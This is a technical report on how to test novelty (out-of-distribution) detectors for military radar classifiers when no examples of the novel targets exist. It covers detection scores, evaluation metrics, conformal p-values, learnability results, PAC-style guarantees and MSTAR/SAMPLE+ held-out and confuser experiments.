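# Validating novelty detectors for military sensing without examples of the novelties that matter

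## What a novelty detector does and which test data are missing

A novelty detector is a program that warns when an input to a classifier is unlike the classifier's training data. For example, an air force might train a radar classifier on images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, personnel carriers and a truck. If the radar then picks up an eleventh type in the field, such as a new air-defence vehicle, the classifier still labels it as one of the ten, perhaps as the truck, because it has no output for "something else". An operator who sees only the word "truck" can't tell that the label is wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this forced choice as a standard feature of traditional classification methods.

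The novelty detector supplies the missing output by scoring how unlike the training data the new image is and flagging the image when the score passes a threshold. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) describes a radar classifier at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that releases its label if the input looks familiar enough and otherwise abstains.

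Research papers call data from the classes and conditions in the training set "in-distribution" (known data), everything else "out-of-distribution" (outliers), and a novelty detector an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. An outlier may belong to a new class, or it may be a known tank seen from a much steeper angle than in the training set. Most detection methods and benchmarks deal only with new classes, according to the US Navy and Air Force study *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025).

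### SAR, MSTAR and other military sensors

The number ten comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s that remains a common test set for target recognition. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, records the echoes along its track and combines them into one image, as if it carried a much longer antenna. SAR works at night and in nearly all weather, but the images are hard to read by eye. A grainy pattern called speckle covers them, and even a small change of viewing angle may change which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*.

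DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the original programme. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, describe its aim at the time as a recogniser that predicted a target's radar signature from a stored model and compared the prediction with the image. The data stayed in use longer than that design. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten vehicle types: the personnel carriers BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, the tanks T-62 and T-72, the 2S1 artillery vehicle, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Zhou and colleagues count 14,557 images at a resolution of 0.3 metres.

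MSTAR is still used partly because replacing it is so expensive. Someone has to fly a radar over real vehicles, as *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* points out. But the set is becoming outdated. Classifiers now score almost perfectly on it, and a newer Chinese set, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 vehicle types and 194,324 images. A more awkward problem is that some classifiers did well on MSTAR even with the vehicles hidden, according to *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*. This suggests that they had learned something about the background. A novelty detector built on such a classifier might respond to an unfamiliar field and miss an unfamiliar vehicle.

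Other military sensors feed similar classifiers. An infrared missile-warning system on an aircraft looks for the hot exhaust of an approaching missile and has to distinguish it from fires, flares and glints of sunlight. A radar-warning receiver identifies a foreign radar by the pattern of its pulses, and sonar systems sort ships and submarines by their sound. A single review by DSIAC (2018), a US defence information centre, covered thermal, acoustic, laser and radar sensing for identifying people and small vehicles from the air. The novelty problem is the same in each case. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), on identifying drones by their radio signals, defines the task as giving every signal from a known class its correct label and labelling all other signals "unknown".

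### From an input to a flag

A neural-network classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Its last layer then turns the features into one raw value per class, called a logit. A novelty detector can use the features or the logits.

The simplest score uses the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they look like probabilities:

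$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline for detection. A low maximum suggests an outlier, so the novelty score can be written

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

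With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94 and the novelty score is 0.06. With logits of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, no class stands out, so the largest probability falls to 0.44 and the novelty score rises to 0.56.

The weakness comes from the exponential, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in the probabilities, whether or not the image resembles anything in the training set. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because detection depends more on the order of the scores than on their exact values, and most real digits got a higher confidence than most of the noise.

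The Mahalanobis distance works from the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each known class as a cloud of points in feature space, densest at the centre and thinning out like a bell curve. From the training images they compute the centre of each cloud, $\mu_c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread around their centres and how they vary together. For a new image with features $f(x)$, the novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

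$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix measures distance in units of normal spread. If the features vary independently, a gap of 4 units adds 1 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 4 units, but 16 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An image can therefore lie far from every cloud and score as highly novel even where softmax gives one class nearly all the probability. The method assumes that the clouds have this regular shape, which is only approximately true of real features.

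With either score, the detector flags the input if $s(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. Known data are enough to set $\lambda$. Rainey and colleagues scored SAR images by their distance from the nearest reference image in feature space. They set $\lambda$ so that 1% of the reference images scored above it. On 10,000 images of the same kind, four versions of their classifier produced false alarms on 1.3% to 1.6%.

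A flag means that an input is unusual, but the classifier's label may still be right. Rainey's classifiers were trained on simulated SAR images with heavy random noise added. When the same kind of images were presented without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of them, depending on the version, but the classifiers still labelled them with high accuracy. Discarding every flagged image would therefore have meant losing many correct labels. The detector flagged fewer of the real MSTAR images taken from similar angles, 16% to 32%, but the classifiers made more errors on them.

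### Measuring a detector on ten inputs

Suppose that a tester runs five known inputs and five outliers through a detector and gets these novelty scores:

| Known inputs | Outliers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the detector flags four of the five outliers, a detection rate of 80%. It also flags one of the five known inputs, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 eliminates the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 60%. Because changing the threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other, a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

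The area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher novelty score than a random known input. Five outliers and five known inputs make 25 pairs. The outlier at 0.15 scores higher than two of the known inputs, the outlier at 0.45 higher than four, and the other three higher than all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

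FPR95 is the share of outliers missed when the threshold accepts 95% of the known inputs, so lower is better. With only five known inputs, the detector has to accept all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. The detector then misses the outliers at 0.15 and 0.45, which makes FPR95 40%.

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and a poor FPR95. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The known data were small photographs of animals and vehicles. With other everyday photographs as outliers, the AUROC was 99.1% and the detector missed 4.3% of the outliers at the 95% threshold. With pictures of house numbers as outliers,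 the AUROC fell only to 89.9%, but the detector missed 51% of them at the same threshold.

FPR95 is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but papers disagree on which class is "positive". Liang and colleagues count known data as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), so a false positive is a missed outlier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count outliers as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for these detectors, so a false positive is a false alarm. On the ten inputs above, catching at least 95% of the outliers means catching all five. That takes a threshold of 0.15, which also flags three of the five known inputs, so FPR95 is 60% under the second convention and 40% under the first. The AUROC is 84% under both. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some published FPR95 figures were different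 metrics for this reason. From here on, FPR95 means the share of outliers missed, and this report uses "detection rate" and "false-alarm rate" instead of "positive" and "negative".

### Why the outliers that matter are missing

Of these measures, only the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold does not depend on which outliers are in the test. The others can change drastically. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a classifier on five of the ten MSTAR types and used the other five as outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 91%. When they swapped the two halves, it fell to 45%, a little worse than guessing. The swap changed the known data as well as the outliers, and the classifier learned from only a quarter of the usual training images, so the choice of outliers may not explain the whole drop.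 Even so, all ten types came from one collection, and testing only the first split would have made the detector look excellent.

The tester has no examples of the target novelties, which are the outliers that the armed forces want the detector to catch, and so cannot test the detector on them. Rainey and colleagues describe the data that deployed classifiers in general will encounter as "impossible to predict and collect before-the-fact". Examples are also missing for reasons more specific to military sensing.

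One reason test data are missing is secrecy. A state that develops a new missile or armoured vehicle has strong reasons to keep foreign sensors from recording it. It can hold trials under cover, move equipment when no satellite is overhead, and save some radar signals for wartime. Foreign analysts may get only a parade photograph, from which they can learn something about a vehicle's shape but little about its radar echo.

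Other target novelties do not exist yet, so intelligence work cannot produce recordings of them. A detector may stay in service for years, and some of the systems it will encounter are still being designed or have not even been planned. Crews also improvise in the field, such as by welding extra armour onto a tank.

Test data are also missing for conditions that have never occurred. Every vehicle in a scene may be a known type, yet peacetime recordings may contain nothing like the scene's combination of smoke, jamming, wreckage and dense traffic. SAR is especially vulnerable to this problem. Zhou and colleagues note that a vehicle's echo depends on its configuration, its camouflage and the angle of the radar. A familiar tank in an unfamiliar state can therefore look new.

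This shortage differs from the ordinary shortage of SAR data, which is largely due to cost. A laboratory with more money could fly more sorties over a T-72, but not over a vehicle whose existence it does not suspect. The gap also persists over time. Once somebody records a new system, developers can add it to the known data and it stops being a target novelty, but the next undisclosed system takes its place. Users cannot easily correct for this in the field either. Lee and Kim observe that the best threshold shifts with the number and type of unknown targets. Because nobody can fix these in advance on a battlefield, they consider case-by-case recalibration impractical.

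Civilian researchers faced a milder form of this problem when they began testing such detectors on neural networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts that earlier anomaly-detection studies had often relied on poor or proprietary data, so researchers used existing public datasets as outliers. Military testers can turn to four kinds of substitute data: outliers from other datasets, auxiliary outliers used to train the classifier (outlier exposure), simulated anomalies, and anomalies built by a red team, an independent group that tries to defeat the detector.

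## What can be measured without any outliers

A useful test result has the form "the detector flags at least X% of outlier family F at a false-alarm rate of at most Y%". An outlier family is a group of outliers with a common origin, such as one vehicle type, one simulator or one red-team idea. An air force might ask whether its radar detector flags at least 90% of images of a certain rocket launcher while raising false alarms on at most 1% of known inputs. Both rates must come from the same detection threshold.

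A tester can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running known inputs through it and counting how many it flags. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the number of known tanks and trucks the detector flags doesn't show how many launchers it will flag when launchers are new to it. Estimating the detection rate without labelled outliers requires assumptions about the outliers, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely which assumptions are enough.

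### Estimating the false-alarm rate

The test needs known inputs that were not used to train the classifier or set the threshold. If the detector flags 50 of 10,000 such inputs, the estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5%. Another 10,000 inputs would probably give a slightly different count, so the tester should also report an interval.

If the detector flags each known input independently with the same probability, the count follows a binomial distribution. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from about 0.37%, where a count of 50 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, to about 0.66%, where a count of 50 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This comfortably supports a claim with Y = 1%, but not one with Y = 0.5%.

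Small test sets can support only weaker claims about the false-alarm rate. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 images, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A test with no false alarms on 300 images is therefore only just enough to support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the rate is at most 1%.

The width of the interval also depends on whether the inputs are independent. A radar that passes a parked tank may record ten nearly identical images, and the detector will tend to flag all ten or none. If the 10,000 inputs consist entirely of such bursts, they amount to about 1,000 independent inputs with 5 flags. The estimate is still 0.5%, but the interval widens to 0.16–1.2%, which no longer supports Y = 1%.

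Setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate does not guarantee that rate. Rainey and colleagues aimed for 1% and got 1.3% to 1.6%. Sampling error in their 10,000 test images does not explain the gap, because even the lowest figure has a confidence interval of about 1.1% to 1.5%. The cause could be a small reference set, or reference images that the network had already seen in training, since their scores may be unusually low.

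### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value is a way of turning any novelty score into a test with a controlled false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the known data into two parts. They train the detector on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, for comparison. If the calibration set has $n$ inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and higher scores mean greater novelty, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

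$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator of the p-value is one more than the number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new input. If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.5%. If the target false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the detector flags every input with a p-value of 1% or less.

The method works because, if the new image is a known input from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking and so has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any score, however complicated the network that produces it. The method assumes that known inputs in the field resemble the calibration set, which may not be true in a crisis.

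The same argument shows why conformal p-values do not control misses. An outlier does not come from the same source as the calibration images, so its score could rank anywhere among theirs. A detector that ignores the image and draws its score at random has valid p-values, but at the 1% level it flags only 1% of outliers, the same rate as for known inputs. A better score would flag more outliers at the same level, but the tester would need to know the outliers' distribution to calculate how many. Bates and colleagues point out that a traditional analysis of detection power requires this distribution, so they compare their methods in another way.

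Even for false alarms, the 1% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the tester has only one. The actual false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)Y$ rounded down. With 999 calibration images and Y = 1%, the actual rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 9,999 images, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

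Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values, which are valid for a single calibration set with a chosen level of confidence. The adjustment raises the p-values, so the detector flags fewer inputs at a given threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%. A tester who needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would therefore have to collect more calibration data. The adjustment holds at all thresholds at once, so the tester may choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

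### Why known data leave the detection rate open

Every useful detector has to accept most known inputs. If a new vehicle produces only images that the detector accepts, the detection rate for that vehicle is 0%. Only a detector that flags every possible input can rule this out, and its false-alarm rate is 100%.

In practice, even a good detector accepts far more than real images of known vehicles, so its blind spot can include images that deserve a warning. The detector reduces thousands of pixels to a single number, and vast numbers of images that no known vehicle would ever produce may get the same low score as a real tank.

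Testers cannot measure the size of the blind spot from known data, either. Suppose two detectors differ only on a set of images that never includes a known input, where one flags everything and the other accepts everything. Their false-alarm rates will be identical however many known inputs the tester uses, but if the launcher's images fall in that set, only the first detector will catch them.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a related theorem in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For any score computed from a single input, there are outlier distributions on which the detector does no better than chance. At every threshold, it flags these outliers exactly as often as known inputs, so the AUROC is 50%. The main assumption is that different inputs can share the same score. The result holds even if the score is computed from the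 exact distribution of the known data.

The proof constructs outliers whose scores have the same distribution as those of the known data, although the inputs themselves are distributed differently. For example, suppose a detector scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, and there is one known class, whose cloud of features is lopsided. Reflecting every point through the centre of the cloud leaves its distance from the centre, and therefore its score, unchanged, but many of the reflected points lie where known data are rare or absent. The theorem does not show whether any real vehicle would produce such features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only once the outliers of interest have been specified, which is why the tester's claim has to name a family F.

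They also prove that if outliers sometimes fall within the range of the known data, no detector can separate the two perfectly. For example, a launcher built on the chassis of a known truck may look just like the truck from some angles, and more training data would not help a detector tell them apart in those images.

Detectors can also miss outliers that do not closely resemble known data. Some detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, and flag improbable images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles, so detection was worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models, because nobody would expect to find a house number among pictures of animals and vehicles, however many they drew. They also show that a model can fit held-out known data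 well and still fail in this way. A tester who checked only the fit could therefore approve a detector that does worse than chance on outliers any person would spot.

### When detection can be learned from known data

The discussion so far has taken the detector as given. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether any training method can, with enough known data, produce a good detector whatever the outliers turn out to be.

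They define a "domain" $D$ as a mixture of one distribution of known data and one of outliers. A training method $A$ sees only a sample $S$ of $n$ known inputs and picks a detector from a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the detectors that a network of a given size can represent. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the average cost of the errors that detector $h$ makes in domain $D$. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some method satisfies

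$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough known data the method has to come close to the best detector in the set, in every domain. A parallel definition uses the AUROC instead of the risk.

Detection is not learnable under risk over the collection of all domains, for any set of detectors that offers a real choice about what to flag, because outliers can overlap with known inputs. Suppose that known inputs are spread evenly over image types 1 to 10 and outliers over types 6 to 15. The detector makes the fewest errors by accepting types 6 to 10 if fewer than half of all inputs are outliers, and by flagging them if more than half are. A sample of known data looks the same in both situations, so no method can get both right. Fang and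 colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Detection is still not learnable under risk if three conditions hold:

- for every possible input, some detector in the set flags it;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the set can accept;
- the set has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way.

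A finite VC dimension does not help when the method sees no outliers, although it makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where the method sees examples from both classes.

The corresponding theorem for the AUROC requires a set of scores in which, for every input, some score ranks that input as the most novel. If the set has a VC dimension of $d$ (defined on comparisons between pairs of inputs), detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$. Even if $d$ is one billion, this threshold is less than a trillion, while five pixels with 256 shades of grey each can form about 1.1 trillion different images.

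Fang and colleagues also have positive results. Because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, a large enough network makes detection learnable if known data and outliers do not overlap. But how large the network must be depends on the number of possible images. With a single known class, the set of detectors has to include practically every way of dividing all possible images into accepted and flagged ones. One method that works is to accept only images that appeared in the training data, but this would take an absurd amount of data.

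More realistic positive results assume a gap between outliers and known data, such as when they differ in both subject and style. A new variant of a known tank doesn't have that gap. Fang and colleagues call the theory of outliers this close to known data an open question, and they advise against expecting any detection algorithm to work universally.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, partly because they relax the definition. "Uniform" learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every domain in the collection. Their relaxed definition, "non-uniform" learnability, lets the method keep collecting known data until it has enough, though nobody can say in advance how long that will take. The table gives their main results.

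| Assumption | Non-uniform learnability | Uniform learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Known data and outliers do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a given distance τ separates them | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as a given limit on how widely the known data spread |
| No overlap, and the density of either the known data or the outliers is smooth to a given degree | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as the same limit |
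| No overlap, and the known data occupy a convex region (in two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As in the previous row, and the known data have a probability density | Yes | No |

The first row holds even with no restriction on the set of detectors. If the outliers can all lie at a single point somewhere among the known data, no finite sample of known data will show where that point is. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when a share α of inputs are outliers, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every such domain. For α = 10%, this bound is 9%. Accepting every input has an error rate of 10%, so in the worst case known data can lower the error rate by at most one percentage point, however much is collected.

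The problem is much easier when there is a gap between the known data and the outliers. If every outlier is more than a distance τ from all known data, the method can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, accept any input that falls inside a ball and flag the rest. This never misses an outlier. It does raise false alarms on known inputs that are more than τ from every training example, but these become rarer as the training set grows.

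However, filling a space with balls may take an enormous number of examples. Five balls can cover known data that fill a line of length 10τ, but data that fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ need at least 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion. Real features usually occupy only a small part of the space, so the true number may be far lower, but a guarantee of eventual success may still be of little use to someone with 15,000 radar images.

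A smooth density helps for a similar reason. If the density of the outliers is zero throughout the known data and cannot change abruptly, it must stay low nearby, so small balls around the training examples will contain few outliers. Convexity is less helpful, because the natural method of accepting everything inside the smallest convex shape around the training examples can flag almost every new known input. This happens when nearly all known data lie on the rim of a disc, where the shape is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners.

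Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. That is plausible for benchmarks, where the outliers are often pictures of something entirely different. For a target novelty, the tester cannot check this assumption. The method with the balls needs τ in advance, and choosing τ requires an assumption about the outliers. If a new launcher's features lie closer than τ to those of a known truck, the guarantee does not apply, and the tester cannot detect this from the known data.

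### A detection rate from unlabelled field data

One method guarantees a detection rate without labelled outliers, but it needs recordings that contain some unlabelled ones. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with the example of insect surveys. Biologists have a clean set of images of known species and many new samples, a share α of which belongs to other species. Nobody has marked which ones, but the biologists may have a fair idea of α. In military sensing, the clean set could be a curated library of vehicle images and the new samples could be everything a radar recorded on patrol.

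Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of clean inputs that score at most $t$, $F_m(t)$ the same share for the field data, and $F_a(t)$ the same share for the outliers among them. The field data are a mixture of known inputs and outliers, so

$$F_m(t) = (1-\alpha)F_0(t) + \alpha F_a(t)$$

The tester can measure $F_m$ and $F_0$. Solving for the remaining curve gives

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

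which is the share of outliers missed at threshold $t$. Suppose that α is 10% and that 98% of clean inputs, but only 88.7% of field inputs, score at most 0.7. Then $F_a(0.7)$ is (0.887 − 0.9 × 0.98)/0.1, or 5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector therefore catches 95% of the outliers with a false-alarm rate of 2%, although nobody has identified a single outlier.

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a chosen value $q$. The guarantee holds regardless of the detector's quality, because a poor detector gets a lower threshold and raises more false alarms. On six standard datasets with $q$ = 5%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, contrasts this approach with earlier research, which had used known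 data to control only false alarms.

Measurement errors are the main difficulty. If the tester had measured 88.9% instead of 88.7% in the example, the estimated miss rate would have been 7% instead of 5%. Dividing by α makes an error in $F_m$ ten times larger when α is 10%, and a hundred times larger when α is 1%. Errors in $F_0$ grow almost as much. If both curves are off by at most $e$, the estimate of $F_a$ is off by at most

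$$\frac{e}{\alpha} + \frac{(1-\alpha)e}{\alpha} = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e$$

To keep this below a tolerance ε, the tester needs $e$ to be at most εα/(2 − α). A standard bound on how far a measured curve can stray from the true one then gives the sample size. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the detector catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of the outliers if the clean set and the field data each contain $n$ inputs, where

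$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, half the logarithm is about 2.18 and the factor for ε is 2,500. If α = 0.1, the last factor is 19², or 361, so $n$ is about 2 million. If α = 0.01, the last factor is 199², or 39,601, and $n$ rises to about 216 million. If α = 0.001, $n$ is about 22 billion.

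All public SAR collections are far smaller than this. With 14,557 images in each set, the size of MSTAR, and α = 0.1, the smallest possible ε is about 0.23. Choosing $q$ = 5% would guarantee a detection rate of only 72%. With 194,324 images in each set, the size of ATRNet-STAR, the guarantee would be 89%.

The bound is pessimistic, however. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues aimed for a detection rate of 98% with 10,000 inputs in each set and α = 0.1. The formula guarantees only about 70%, but the detection rate averaged 97.5% over 100 runs. With α = 0.01, the formula guarantees nothing, but the average was 93.2%. The method may therefore be useful with much less data than the theorem requires, though without the guarantee.

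No amount of data helps when α is zero. As α approaches zero, the factor (2 − α)/α grows without limit, and so does the required sample. At zero, the field data are just more known data, and the formula for $F_a$ becomes zero divided by zero. An undisclosed weapon has an α of zero if its owner has never switched it on within range of a foreign sensor.

The tester also needs to know α or an upper limit on it. Overestimating α is safe as long as outliers tend to score higher than known inputs, but it causes more false alarms. In the example above, assuming 11% instead of 10% would raise the estimated miss rate at the same threshold from 5% to 13%, so the algorithm would choose a lower threshold. In tests on the standard datasets, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. Underestimating α is worse, because the algorithm may then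 set the threshold too high and miss more outliers than its guarantee allows.

Estimating α from the field data requires another assumption. If half of the outliers were indistinguishable from known inputs, field data with 10% outliers would look exactly like field data with 5% outliers that were all distinguishable. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) explains that the usual remedy is to assume that the outlier distribution does not contain a share of the known distribution. Adversaries who use camouflage and decoys try to make outliers look like known inputs, which would violate this assumption.

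A further assumption is that the known inputs in the field have the same distribution as the clean set. Wald and Saria replace it with the weaker assumption that inputs that were rare in the past are still fairly rare among the known inputs in the field. Their method flags as many field inputs as it can while keeping the false-alarm rate on the old data low. They also prove that without some such assumption, every method has cases where it is wrong at least half the time on average, even though a perfect detector exists.

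For military use, the most serious limitation is that future outliers have to come from the same distribution as those already in the field data. That assumption is reasonable for insects in a stream, but an adversary can deploy something new precisely because it has not been seen before. Liu and colleagues write that assuming a fixed distribution of outliers is "not appropriate for adversarial settings" and that these settings need a different kind of guarantee.

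Even if the distribution stays fixed, the guarantee covers outliers as a whole, not each type of outlier. Suppose 99% of the unfamiliar objects on a patrol route are farm and construction machines and 1% are new rocket launchers. A detector that catches 95% of all outliers could still miss every launcher. To check whether it does, the tester would need images labelled as launchers, or images of something similar enough to stand in for them.

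## Choosing and checking stand-in outlier datasets

The stand-ins that are easiest to obtain come from existing data. For a radar classifier of military vehicles, a tester can use vehicles from the classifier's own dataset, similar vehicles of no military interest (confusers), buildings, trees and other background objects (clutter), and images unrelated to radar. Because these sources reveal different weaknesses, the tester should treat each vehicle type and each kind of clutter as a separate outlier family with its own detection rate.

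### Holding out known classes in rotation

To hold out a class, the tester removes one vehicle type, such as the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, from the training set and retrains the classifier on the other nine. The tester then sets the threshold on known data and counts how many ZSU-23-4 images the detector flags. For the next round, the tester puts the ZSU-23-4 back and removes another vehicle type. Ten rounds require ten training runs and give ten detection rates.

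The held-out images come from the same radar as the known data, at the same resolution and with the same processing, so the detector can't detect them from a change in sensor. The task can also be hard. A classifier trained on the BTR-60 but not the BTR-70 has to distinguish two related personnel carriers, and a new variant of a known vehicle would pose a similar problem. However, the results evaluate the method of building detectors more than the finished product, because the air force will field a classifier trained on all ten vehicles, and the tester has measured only the ten classifiers trained with a vehicle held out.

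Holding out several vehicles at once gives many more combinations, with 252 ways to divide ten vehicles into five known and five held out. Lee and Kim's two opposite splits were part of a series of five. The table compares the Mahalanobis score with OpenMax and a correlation score on all five splits. OpenMax models how far training images lie from the centre of their class and estimates the probability that a new image belongs to no known class. The correlation score measures how closely the features of a new image correlate with those of the training images.

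| Held-out vehicles | Mahalanobis AUROC | OpenMax AUROC | Correlation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 45% | 62% | 66% |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 72% | 64% | 83% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 46% | 62% | 87% |
| BTR-60, BTR-70, D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 92% | 88% | 91% |

A laboratory that tried only the first split would have chosen the Mahalanobis score. On the fourth split, that score does worse than guessing, while the correlation score reaches 87%. Mahalanobis and OpenMax both average about 70%, but their worst results are 45% and 62%, respectively. Since nobody knows which split a new launcher will resemble, the worst result matters at least as much as the average.

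### Confusers and clutter

Confusers are objects that a radar operator could mistake for a target, such as a civilian truck or a bulldozer. They belong in the test because battlefields contain many of them. Testers can use them without removing any classes from the classifier's training data, which they would have to do to test with held-out classes.

The US Air Force has a test set of this kind, called SAMPLE+. It extends SAMPLE, the set of paired simulated and measured radar images of ten military vehicles, by adding more MSTAR targets. It poses two challenges, one on rejecting confusers and one on rejecting clutter. A detector that models the classifier's features as a mixture of bell curves beat the baseline by more than 10 percentage points on these challenges, without seeing any outliers in training.

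Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, divided the SAMPLE+ vehicles into three groups:

- ten "mission targets", which the classifier has to name;
- three "in-library confusers", which it sees in training without their names and learns to reject;
- "out-of-library confusers", which it meets only in the test.

Training pushed the feature vectors of mission targets to a length of at least 50 and those of in-library confusers towards zero. The detector then flagged images with short feature vectors. The training images were mostly simulated, and all the test images were real. The table shows how the results changed when the researchers added 250 real images to the training set and when they averaged 25 separately trained networks.

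| Networks | Real training images | AUROC for confusers | Accuracy on mission targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82% | 43% |
| 1 | 250 | 91% | 86% |
| 25 | 0 | 80% | 35% |
| 25 | 250 | 95% | 92% |

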